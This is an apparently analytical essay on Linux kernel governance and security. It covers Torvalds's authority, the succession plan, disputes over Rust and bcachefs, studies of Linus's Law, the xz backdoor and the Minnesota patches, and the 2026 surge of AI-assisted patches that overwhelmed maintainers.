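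Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, thought the study seemed fundamentally flawed, though partly helpful. He quotes Nagle's explanation that the smaller figure assumes open source still exists but its most widely used packages have been deleted. The larger figure, $8.8 trillion, assumes something much less likely, that companies would neither share replacements nor buy them from one another. If open source disappeared, software companies would sell the same replacement to many customers, so the real loss would probably be far smaller.

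The smaller figure has the opposite problem. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) points out that estimates based on lines of code ignore maintenance and non-technical work. For the kernel, they would leave out much of what reviewers and maintainers do. They also value a long file of hardware definitions the same as difficult code of equal length.

One common method, COCOMO, in its simplest version estimates effort in person-months as 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05. By this formula, the kernel's 31.4 million lines would take about 126,500 person-months, or 10,500 years of work for one person. At $100,000 a year, that would cost about $1.05 billion. According to Heise's *Harvard study*, all the code in C, the kernel's main language, that the study covered had a supply-side value of only $406 million, so the study probably includes little of the kernel.

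AI makes replacement cost an even less reliable guide to value. If coding agents can write a substitute cheaply, the estimated value of the existing code falls, even though it is just as useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that someone still has to choose, adapt, verify and maintain open-source code. Those costs may fall too, but a count of lines doesn't measure them.

Another approach is to estimate how much the whole economy would lose without open-source software. Carter and Hermansen (2026), who work for the Linux Foundation, say in *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* that the average country's GDP would be more than 2% lower in the long run. This figure covers all open-source software, so it does not give a value for the kernel either.

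### Does a commons staffed by firms fit Benkler's theory?

The kernel fits Benkler's idea of a commons well, because everyone can use the code and nobody owns it exclusively. It also still has the allocation gain. If each pair of the 227 employers needed a contract to work on each other's code, there would be 25,651 contracts. The GPL replaces these with one set of terms. Kuninori Morimoto of the chipmaker Renesas could reorganise sound code that his employer's competitors also use, without anyone negotiating a deal.

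The information gain is much weaker because an Intel engineer whose job is to support a new Intel chip has much less choice of tasks than the volunteers Benkler described. Managers may even choose better than volunteers, since they know which chips are coming and what customers have asked for. Some employees choose their own work, and companies often hire people who were already contributing, but we can't tell from employer statistics how common this is.

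So a large part of kernel development is ordinary production inside firms, and peer production happens mainly when developers from different firms review and combine the results. Benkler treated paid developers as exceptions in 2002, which is clearly wrong for the kernel today. His later account allows for employers as long as they do not run the shared project. No company employs enough patch authors or maintainers to run the kernel alone, but many of the people who decide which patches to accept work for companies that submit them.

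## Who decides in the kernel, and what limits their power?

Companies pay for most of the kernel's development, but no company can make Linus Torvalds accept a patch. He has the final say over the mainline and also owns the trademark on the name "Linux". Nobody elected him, and contributors have no higher authority to appeal to. His power is limited in practice because he depends on maintainers who can ignore his wishes.

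Senior maintainers met in Tokyo in December 2025, and LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reported their discussions. Torvalds repeated an old request that the managers of linux-next, the shared test version, drop a maintainer's repository when its patches break linux-next, and leave it out until the fault is fixed. Mark Brown, who helps run linux-next, mentioned a maintainer who refuses to put fixes into it at all. He also said that the graphics developers caused the most trouble by copying patches from one branch to another. Dave Airlie, the graphics maintainer, replied that a subsystem of that size had to work this way. He invited the others to design a better process but didn't believe they could.

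Maintainers have more control over the people who send them patches. Airlie also said that graphics maintainers were about a year away from refusing new drivers written in C. In 2023 the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski turned down patches from an employee of Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip company under sanctions, more than a year before the project as a whole acted on sanctions. A rejected contributor can complain to Torvalds, but Torvalds relies on maintainers to judge thousands of patches he will never read, so he has good reason not to overrule them often.

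### A summit, a board and a foundation

The Tokyo meeting was the Maintainers Summit, a yearly invitation-only gathering of a few dozen people. According to *Call for topics for the 2026 Maintainers Summit*, proposing a good topic is one of the best ways to get invited. For several earlier summits, Torvalds gave the organisers a list of people to consider.

Developers do elect the Technical Advisory Board, whose ten members serve two-year terms, with half the seats up for election each year. To vote in 2025, a developer needed at least three commits since the start of 2024 that credited them as, for example, an author, reviewer or tester (Ojeda, 2025, *2025 LF Technical Advisory Board election*). Only 265 of the 1,054 registered voters cast a ballot, according to Ojeda's announcement of the results.

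When Corbet (2025) stepped down after 18 years on the Technical Advisory Board (TAB), he wrote in *An open seat on the TAB* that the board has "almost no power at all". It cannot compel anybody to do anything, but its members calm quarrels and usually know the right person to talk to. Since late 2024, however, it has had one formal power. It can vote by a two-thirds majority to ban someone temporarily from kernel development for breaking the code of conduct. The ban works only if Torvalds and the maintainers stop taking that person's patches.

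The board exists because companies once tried to direct the kernel and failed. In the early 2000s an industry group called the Open Source Development Laboratory published specifications for Linux, and kernel developers resented what they saw as orders. The developers asked for a say in the group's decisions, and in 2006 the group created the board and gave it a seat among the group's directors. The board kept that seat when the group became part of the Linux Foundation the following year.

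Corbet explains that the foundation employs Torvalds and the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman and pays for the kernel.org servers. It could threaten to stop paying Torvalds, but he would presumably have another job within days, and the foundation would lose much of its influence with developers.

### Replacing Torvalds

For most of the kernel's history, nobody had written down what should happen if Torvalds suddenly could not continue. The summit agreed on a process in December 2025. On 23 January 2026 Dan Williams of Intel posted a draft that he called "a plan for a plan", and named the file "conclave", after the meeting that elects a pope (Williams (2026), in *Documentation: Project continuity*). The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity* now sets out these steps:

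1. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit opens a discussion with the people invited to it. The chair of the Technical Advisory Board is the backup organiser.
2. Those people and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person, and may bring in other maintainers. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board chooses whom to invite.
3. The meeting considers how to manage the mainline in the way that best serves the long-term health of the project and its community.
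4. Within two weeks, a representative tells the other developers what will happen next.

The group could appoint one successor or share the job among several people. The plan contains no voting rule, so if the group were divided, it would have to invent one. The plan also applies only when the people in charge of the mainline are unwilling or unable to go on, so developers could not use it to remove Torvalds if he were willing and able to continue.

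Work on the kernel would probably continue if Torvalds suddenly became unavailable. Several people can add changes to his repository, and Kroah-Hartman ran the last weeks of version 4.19 in 2018 while Torvalds took a break. Torvalds told the summit that he had recently signed a new contract with the foundation and did not plan to leave soon.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints have more influence when the people making them could plausibly leave. But an easy exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most may be the first to go. Loyalty keeps some of them arguing for longer.

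Unlike most workers who quit, an angry kernel developer can copy the entire kernel and continue working on it elsewhere. Torvalds therefore keeps his authority only while contributors send their work to his maintainers and distributors build on his version. Distributors such as Red Hat and Debian package Linux for users, most of whom never download anything from Torvalds. If the big distributors all took their kernels from somebody else, his repository would effectively be a fork.

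Keeping a fork going is much harder than starting one. The people who leave get the code and its history, but not the trademark, the kernel.org servers or the maintainers who stay behind. They also have to keep up with the mainline. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 14,344 changes in version 6.19 clash with the fork's own code and each clash takes an hour to resolve. That is 143 hours of work in ten weeks, roughly a third of one person's working hours. If the fork has changed so much that 10% clash, keeping up takes nearly four people working full-time. The work increases as the fork becomes more different from the mainline, even though being different is the reason for having a fork.

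Most kernel forks therefore stay close to the mainline. Google's Android kernel drifted far from it around 2010, and developers on both sides then spent years bringing them back together. People unhappy with a kernel decision usually argue, and if that fails, they quit without forking the kernel. Four disputes show how this works.

### The code of conduct, 2018

On 16 September 2018 Torvalds apologised for years of abusive emails and said he would take time off to get help. The same day, he replaced the kernel's short "Code of Conflict" with a code of conduct adapted from the Contributor Covenant, which many open-source projects use. Kroah-Hartman had prepared the change, and most members of the Technical Advisory Board had signed it.

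Some developers opposed the new code of conduct, and others mainly disliked that it had skipped the public review that even a small patch normally gets. Maintainers also worried about a clause under which they could be penalised for not enforcing it. A few opponents, mostly anonymous, urged contributors to withdraw permission to use their software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, explained why the GPL does not allow this, which would give every past contributor a veto over the whole project.

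Torvalds came back after about five weeks. By then Kroah-Hartman had added a document that explained how the project would interpret the code of conduct and made it less threatening to maintainers. In November, Rostedt wrote in *Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board Elections* (2018) that the board was still helping to refine the code of conduct and was the first point of contact for complaints. So a few insiders made the decision, and other developers had some influence on the details afterwards.

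### The Russian maintainers, 2024

In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people from the MAINTAINERS file, nearly all with Russian email addresses. In the patch, he cited only "various compliance requirements". Several of those removed had maintained drivers for years, and nobody had accused them of bad work.

Torvalds refused to reverse the change and dismissed many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls. He added that, as a Finn, he was not going to support Russian aggression. James Bottomley, a longtime maintainer, gave a clearer explanation a few days later. He said lawyers had advised that people who worked for companies under American sanctions could not stay in the file, and he apologised for how the project had handled it.

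Objecting achieved very little here, because neither Torvalds nor the foundation could safely ignore American law. The people who lost their roles kept all their rights under the GPL but no longer had an official part in deciding what went into the kernel. Russia's digital ministry talked of building a separate community with other countries, but no rival has appeared with anywhere near as many developers as the mainline kernel.

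### Rust, 2025

Most of the kernel is written in C, a language that makes it easy to make dangerous mistakes with memory. Rust prevents many of these mistakes, and Torvalds began accepting it as an experiment in 2022. In January 2025 developers proposed code that would let drivers written in Rust use the kernel's DMA functions, which let devices read and write memory without involving the processor. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained those functions, rejected the proposal. The new code was in a separate directory and other people had offered to maintain it, but he thought mixing languages would make the whole kernel harder to maintain.

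Hector Martin, who led the project to run Linux on Apple's newer computers, urged the Rust developers to bypass Hellwig and send the code straight to Torvalds. He also took the quarrel to social media. Torvalds told him that Martin himself might be the problem, and that pressure from social media made Torvalds less willing to help. Martin stepped down as a kernel maintainer, and a week later he left the Apple project too.

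Torvalds settled the technical question two weeks after his reply to Martin. He wrote that Hellwig was free to ignore Rust and keep it out of the DMA code, but could not control how other people used that code. Hellwig gave up maintaining the DMA functions within days, and the Rust code went into version 6.15.

Rust's supporters won, but they had also lost one of their best-known members, much as Hirschman would have predicted. At the Tokyo summit the maintainers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust work, said that the kernel's Rust code had grown fivefold in a year and had brought in new developers and maintainers (*Leading items*).

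### Bcachefs, 2025

Bcachefs is a file system, the part of a kernel that organises data on a disk. Its author, Kent Overstreet, got it into the mainline as an experimental feature in version 6.7. In November 2024 the Technical Advisory Board approved a ban on his contributions to version 6.13 after he sent another developer an abusive message. Overstreet then wrote more patches than anyone else for three releases in a row, including 358 of the 14,639 in version 6.16, by Corbet's count.

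In June 2025, after the merge window had closed, Overstreet sent Torvalds a new tool that could reset a damaged file system to an earlier state. It had already rescued the data of one user who had no backups. In his reply to *bcachefs fixes for 6.16-rc3* (2025), Torvalds objected that this was no time for new features. Overstreet answered that rules should sometimes give way to common sense, and that he, not Torvalds, was responsible for bcachefs's users. In the same discussion, Theodore Ts'o pointed out that late features can introduce faults, especially in sensitive parts of a file system.

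Overstreet also argued that other file systems had been allowed late fixes. Josef Bacik, a developer of the rival file system btrfs, checked this in his reply to *bcachefs fixes for 6.16-rc4*. After the second release candidate, btrfs had averaged about 20 patches per version and never had more than 55, while bcachefs averaged about 64. The comparison is a little unfair because a young file system needs more fixes, but it weakens Overstreet's claim that he was only doing what others did.

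Torvalds accepted the tool but wrote that he and Overstreet would be "parting ways". Kyle Sanderson, a bcachefs user, asked him to reconsider, suggesting that a co-maintainer or a senior file-system developer could handle the patches instead. On 29 August Torvalds marked bcachefs as "externally maintained". In *Bcachefs goes to "externally maintained"*, Corbet (2025) took this to mean that few further changes would get in. Torvalds removed the code entirely for version 6.18, as Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 6.18 to Ship Without Bcachefs* reported.

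Bcachefs survives as a module that people add to their kernels themselves. This takes much less work than forking the kernel, because Overstreet has to maintain only his own part. But he now has to keep up with the kernel's changing internal interfaces himself. The project lost its most active contributor because of Torvalds's decision, and it had no formal procedure for making that decision.

### Elected leaders and entrenched ones

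Unlike the kernel, Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, elects its leader every year. Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro (2007), in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, followed the project from 1993 to 2006 through interviews, mailing lists and election records. Debian's first leaders had informal authority, like Torvalds. After arguments about how much a leader could decide alone, the members adopted a constitution in 1998. They can overturn the leader's decisions or remove the leader by a vote.

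O'Mahony and Ferraro found that Debian's members created formal authority and limited it with votes. At first they mainly valued technical skill in a leader. Later they gave more weight to building the organisation, and accepted a broader role for the leader than the one they had designed. Regular elections let them make this change without a crisis. Debian is only one project, though, and its members cared enough about procedure to write a constitution, so other projects might not get the same results.

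Debian maintainers also face a formal check that kernel maintainers do not. In October 2025 Debian's Technical Committee overrode a maintainer's preference on systemd, the software that starts and manages a system's other services, according to LWN's *Leading items* of 16 October. Debian's constitution requires a three-to-one majority to override a maintainer. Formal rules have not stopped people from leaving. When the committee first chose systemd in 2014, on the chairman's casting vote after a tie, some opponents started a fork of Debian called Devuan.

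An open project can also become less open as it grows. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that even democratic organisations end up under the control of a small, lasting elite. They used complete records from 683 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Anyone could edit most pages, but only administrators could block users or delete pages. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones undid more of the work of experienced contributors who were not administrators.

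These are correlations, and a wiki with good administrators may not need more of them. But the correlations contradict the hope that a project open to contributions will also keep its leadership open. The kernel shows a similar pattern even where developers vote. Kroah-Hartman and Ts'o were both on the first Technical Advisory Board in 2006, and they won seats again in December 2025. Voters may well have thought them the best candidates, since long experience is most of what the board offers.

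Open code therefore does not guarantee open decision-making. A licence like the GPL lets anyone leave and develop their own version of the code, but it does not give contributors the right to vote, to be heard or to be told why something was refused. Projects have to add those rights themselves. Debian added far more of them than the kernel did, although it distributes the kernel that Torvalds controls.

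## Do more readers of the code mean fewer bugs?

Linus's Law implies that a bug is more likely to be found when more people read the code. As with Raymond's testers, the chance that at least one of *n* independent readers finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each reader's chance. If *p* is one in a thousand, 100 readers have about a 10% chance of finding the bug, 1,000 readers have about a 63% chance, and it takes nearly 3,000 to reach 95%. Researchers can test the law by checking whether code that more people read has fewer bugs, and whether those bugs get fixed sooner.

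The formula depends on how many people read the code, not how many use it. If a million people use a program but only 50 ever read a particular file, there is a 95% chance that all 50 will miss the bug.

Readers with similar training also tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of finding any given bug of one kind, and no chance of finding bugs of another kind, which make up 90% of all bugs. The average chance is still one in a thousand, but 1,000 readers now find only 10% of the bugs instead of 63%, and further readers add almost nothing.

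After a reader finds a bug, someone still has to report it, write a patch and get it accepted, and then users have to install the new version. Attackers can read the code too, and they keep what they find to themselves.

### More developers, more vulnerabilities

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's law on the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They counted how many developers had changed each file before the release, then checked which files turned out to contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain one.

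*Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) repeated the analysis with newly discovered vulnerabilities. It covered 10,454 files that 557 developers had changed over 16 months. Of the files changed by at least nine developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But those files made up less than a tenth of all vulnerable files.

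This fits poorly with Linus's Law but does not refute it, because people who change a file can add mistakes as well as notice them. The vulnerable files had gone through an average of 14.2 commits, compared with 4.0 for the others, so developers had more chances to make a mistake. Researchers may also look harder for flaws in important files. One result supports Raymond. Files were more likely to be vulnerable when otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them, perhaps because the groups did not check each other's code.

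A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, came closer to counting readers. Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities. According to its abstract, files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Developers may well ask more people to review code that already looks risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes.

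So the skill of the readers may matter more than their number. In the formula, ten specialists who each have a 5% chance of spotting a bug find it 40% of the time, about four times as often as 100 readers who each have a 0.1% chance. An analysis of the kernel by Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, identified 117 "super-reviewers" who catch bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else.

### How long bugs survive

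*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the commit that introduced a vulnerability and the commit that fixed it. It covered 5,914 vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from 11 open-source projects. Other people had already traced 1,171 of these to the commits that introduced them. For the rest, the paper estimated the date of introduction from the age of the code that the fix changed. Individual estimates could be years out, but the errors largely cancelled in the averages.

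| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| PHP | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if every remaining flaw had the same chance of being fixed each day, regardless of its age. At a mean lifetime of 4.7 years, developers would fix about 19% of the kernel's remaining vulnerabilities each year. This estimate is too high because the data leave out flaws that nobody has found.

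The average age of the kernel vulnerabilities that developers fix has also been rising. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers are more likely to be adding flaws at least as fast as they remove them than to be introducing fewer new flaws and clearing out old ones. The latter should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed exponential.

Ordinary bugs do not last as long. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 kernel bugs whose fixes carried a "Fixes" tag, which names the commit that caused the bug. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. Only 158 had a CVE number, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study. A security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, so there is less pressure to find and fix it than a bug that crashes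 people's laptops.

Qu traced one bug to August 2006, when a developer accidentally introduced it while fixing another fault in the networking code. It remained for 19 years. To reproduce it, a developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Thousands of people worked on the kernel in those years, but hardly any would have had a reason to do that.

The same data overstate any improvement in how quickly developers find bugs. They show that none of the bugs introduced in 2010 were found within a year, compared with 69% of those from 2022. Developers did not widely use the "Fixes" tag until around 2014, so quick repairs from 2010 are missing. Bugs from 2022 that will take ten years to find are also missing, which makes the recent figure look better than it is. Corbet ran into this problem of undiscovered bugs when he compared how many bugs were introduced and fixed in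 each kernel version. In 2022, version 5.0 seemed to be the first with more bugs fixed than introduced. By 2025, developers had found more of its bugs, and version 5.8 appeared to be the first instead.

### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011, one of its developers reviewed and accepted a contribution that contained a small mistake. The mistake let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, and the public learned about it on 7 April 2014. About half a million websites were vulnerable.

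When Heartbleed was discovered, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from consulting. Companies worth billions of dollars depended on it, but each could leave the maintenance to someone else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others then pledged millions of dollars through the Linux Foundation, and some of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

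Heartbleed lasted a little over two years, which is short for a vulnerability in OpenSSL. Two teams found it at about the same time, so it was probably not very hard to find once skilled people looked. A lack of money may make such mistakes more common as well as harder to find. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, developers with a high workload make most of the commits that contribute to vulnerabilities.

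### The Minnesota patches, 2021

Reviewers usually assume that a contributor is trying to improve the program. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested this assumption by sending patches to the kernel's maintainers under false names. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. Wu and Lu intended to stop the patches before anyone merged them, and wrote a paper about the experiment. They had not asked the maintainers for permission.

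In April 2021, after another researcher in the group sent patches that looked useless, Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then rechecked 435 earlier commits from its staff and students. They found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, while others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The Technical Advisory Board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the 2020 experiment. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

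So reviewers did better at catching the deliberate flaws than honest mistakes, though a handful of patches is too few to tell how they would do against a determined attacker. Checking the old commits also took volunteers and company staff away from other work. A project can ban a university that uses its own name, but an attacker could get around a ban by inventing a new one.

### The xz backdoor, 2024

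Lasse Collin maintained xz, a widely used compression program, as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan sent useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, which have left little trace elsewhere, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin replied that he had been dealing with mental health problems. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing official versions.

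In February 2024 he published one that contained a hidden backdoor, which could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Nobody found it by reading the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing database software, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and announced the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after its release. By then it had reached only test versions of the main distributions.

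Raymond could fairly count Freund's discovery as a success for the more careful version of his law, since Freund was one of many testers and could trace the problem into the source code. But Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and another tester might have ignored the delay. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust that let him bypass review. Kernel maintainers can check one another's work to some extent, but Collin was working almost alone.

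### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, 2026

In spring 2026, researchers published a series of serious kernel flaws that let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The first, Copy Fail, was nine years old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. The security firm Theori found it with help from its own AI tools. InfoQ (2026) reports that Theori told the kernel's security team on 23 March and that the fix entered the mainline kernel on 1 April. On 29 April, Theori published the flaw and a working attack, before the major distributions had shipped the fix.

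The kernel's security team does not warn distributions about such flaws. It finds the right maintainer, helps fix the bug and publishes the patch like any other. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), Kroah-Hartman wrote that Copy Fail stood out only after the attack code became public. On 25 April the kernel team had published severity scores for 168 flaws, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail scored 7.8.

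When a critic called this process opaque and hostile, Kroah-Hartman replied, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" He says the kernel has worked this way for most of the time since 2005. The argument for this process is that a list of people to warn in advance would either leave out most users or be so long that the information would leak. But many companies want to test every change, so they use older kernels with selected fixes, and they cannot easily tell which of hundreds of patches are urgent.

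The next flaw showed why secrecy is hard in a public project. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag on 30 April and agreed to keep it secret until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. On 7 May another developer, Trevor, published a related attack he had worked out from public code changes. "Anyone can read code commits," he told Open Source For You, in *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*. Kim then released his own findings, although no complete fix was ready. Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had released patches by the next day, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*.

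A third group released Fragnesia on 13 May without advance notice. According to Kim's analysis, the fix for Dirty Frag had accidentally introduced this vulnerability about a week earlier, but the group thought older kernels were affected too. Schaumann, in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, complained that the group seemed to be advertising an AI service for finding vulnerabilities.

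The stable team had to publish several updates within days. Artem Tashkinov proposed replacing its numbered updates with a continuous stream of fixes (Brown, 2026, *Zack's Kernel News*). That could get fixes to users sooner, but companies would still want to test them, and a rushed fix can introduce another flaw.

### More findings than fixes

An AI model can read every file in a project, so a shortage of readers need no longer be the main obstacle to finding bugs. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them don't amount to a thousand independent readers, but they can work through code that no person has looked at for years.

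People still have to deal with what the models find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the project had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. The count came from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which put the total on Anthropic's list at 37,966 findings, about 0.6% of which had a recorded fix. Since September the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

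Some of the findings were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Each wrong report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Kroah-Hartman's backlog suggests that some maintainers have little time to spare. In early September he posted that his to-do folder held 4,807 messages, of which 1,732 were about USB, a mature part of the kernel.

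However, the 217 fixes understate what Glasswing has achieved. The list covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Open-source code can also get fixed quickly when companies supply the labour. For example, IBM and Red Hat repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries (Gonzales, 2026, *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities*).

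### Is closed code safer?

Closed code is harder to attack because attackers cannot read the source or watch developers prepare a fix. A company can also finish a patch in private and send it to all its customers on the same day. Dirty Frag would probably have stayed secret for longer in a closed kernel. Unlike Torvalds, a company can also order its staff to fix a backlog. Anthropic, which has an interest in Glasswing's success, says that a recent Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle is fixing flaws several times faster than before.

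Secrecy also hinders outsiders who want to help. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under idealised conditions, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally. Any real advantage therefore has to come from something that breaks this balance, such as a company with more testers than its attackers have, or an open project with many skilled volunteers. Closed code does not keep out patient intruders either. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in the closed network software of SolarWinds, which sent it to about 18,000 customers. Nobody exposed it for about nine months.

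Vulnerability counts cannot show whether open code has fewer flaws than closed code. Companies can fix flaws in closed products without telling anyone, while the kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, a FreeBSD forum discussion, quotes this policy. Linux would therefore look worse than a closed program with the same flaws. The time from a flaw's introduction to its repair is a fairer measure, but outsiders need the code's history to calculate it, and companies rarely publish that history.

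Comparisons can show that known flaws are fixed faster in one product than in another. To show that openness was the reason, researchers would need open and closed programs that were alike in age, purpose, funding and how hard people had searched them for flaws. Chromium and OpenSSL are both open source, yet vulnerabilities lasted more than three times as long in OpenSSL. Chromium has a large paid staff at Google and much newer code, and either could matter more than whether the public can read the code.

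## What happens when AI writes and reviews kernel patches?

AI tools made kernel patches much easier to write in 2026, so the year is a rough test of Benkler's condition that integration, the work of checking and combining contributions, must take little effort. If maintainers had already been accepting as many patches as they could handle, a large increase in submissions would have lengthened the queue without getting many more patches into the kernel.

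In fact, many more got in, according to the counts by Corbet and Vaughan-Nichols:

| | 6.19 (February) | 7.0 (April) | 7.3 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 14,344 | 14,251 | 18,765 |
| Developers | 2,134 | 2,362 | 3,021 |
| First-time contributors | 333 | 489 | 807 |

Between versions 6.19 and 7.3, the number of changes rose by 31% and the number of developers by 42%. (Corbet first counted 2,141 developers for version 6.19 and later gave the figure as 2,134.) Version 7.3 also took about nine weeks instead of ten, so maintainers accepted roughly 298 changes a day, up from 205. Either they had time to spare, or they worked longer, reviewed less carefully or got help from AI themselves. These totals don't show which, and they exclude patches that maintainers rejected or never read.

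### How much of the growth came from AI?

Vaughan-Nichols attributes the size of version 7.3 to AI-related fixes and hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips. The definitions and the code that came with them made up about a third of the first test version's patch. But they explain little of the growth in the table, because a single commit can add thousands of lines of definitions.

The next merge window, for version 7.4, brought in 19,671 commits, compared with the previous record of 16,267 for version 7.3. (These counts seem to include merges, commits that only join two lines of development, so they are not comparable with the table.) Rudra reports that Torvalds mainly blamed AI for the increase. To a lesser extent, he blamed the expectation that 7.4 would be a long-term release. Such releases get updates for years, which gives developers a reason to hurry their work into them. That expectation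 can't explain why every merge window since version 7.0 had been bigger than the one before.

Direct evidence of AI's role is incomplete. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line to patches they wrote with AI. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only 31 commits in version 7.0 had one, compared with about 10% of the 18,533 commits in version 7.3 up to its seventh test version. Some of that increase may reflect more honest disclosure, and many contributors still left the line out. Corbet suspected in April that quite a few newcomers were using AI, but called this guesswork. In September Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version, but nobody had checked this, according to Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026).

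AI is still the most likely explanation for most of the growth. None of the other proposed causes would bring in so many new people at once, and the maintainers who read the patches say they can see the difference.

### What the reviewers noticed

In March the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski sent Torvalds a batch of fixes almost twice the usual size. He suspected that AI was helping people fix problems they would once have ignored, but he wrote in *Networking for v7.0-rc3* (2026) that the data did not necessarily support this. By version 7.3 he was more certain. His subsystem had taken 632 patches as fixes and 648 as new development. He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 were "AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications", and said his team was "completely overwhelmed".

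Correct but low-priority patches can still do harm by taking up review time. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 40 patches a week. If 40 arrive and 30 are worth having, the kernel gains 30. If AI doubles submissions to 80 and half are worth having, there are 40 useful patches instead of 30, but a reviewer who reads 40 of the 80, chosen at random, will accept only about 20.

In November Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews memory-management code, stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains, which leaves other maintainers with more to review. He kept his role as a maintainer, according to the message quoted in TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, although some headlines said he was stepping down. He said AI-generated work had arrived weekly, then daily, and had become "half of what I see in review", as Slashdot's *Linus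 Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports.

Torvalds complained too, but mostly about timing and effort. In May he asked people who found bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch and "add some real value on top of what the AI did" (Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.1-rc4*). A week later he objected to trivial changes arriving while developers were trying to stabilise the release, according to Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026). By August he was calling large test versions late in the release cycle the "new normal" and linking them to fixes for problems that AI reviews had found (TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*).

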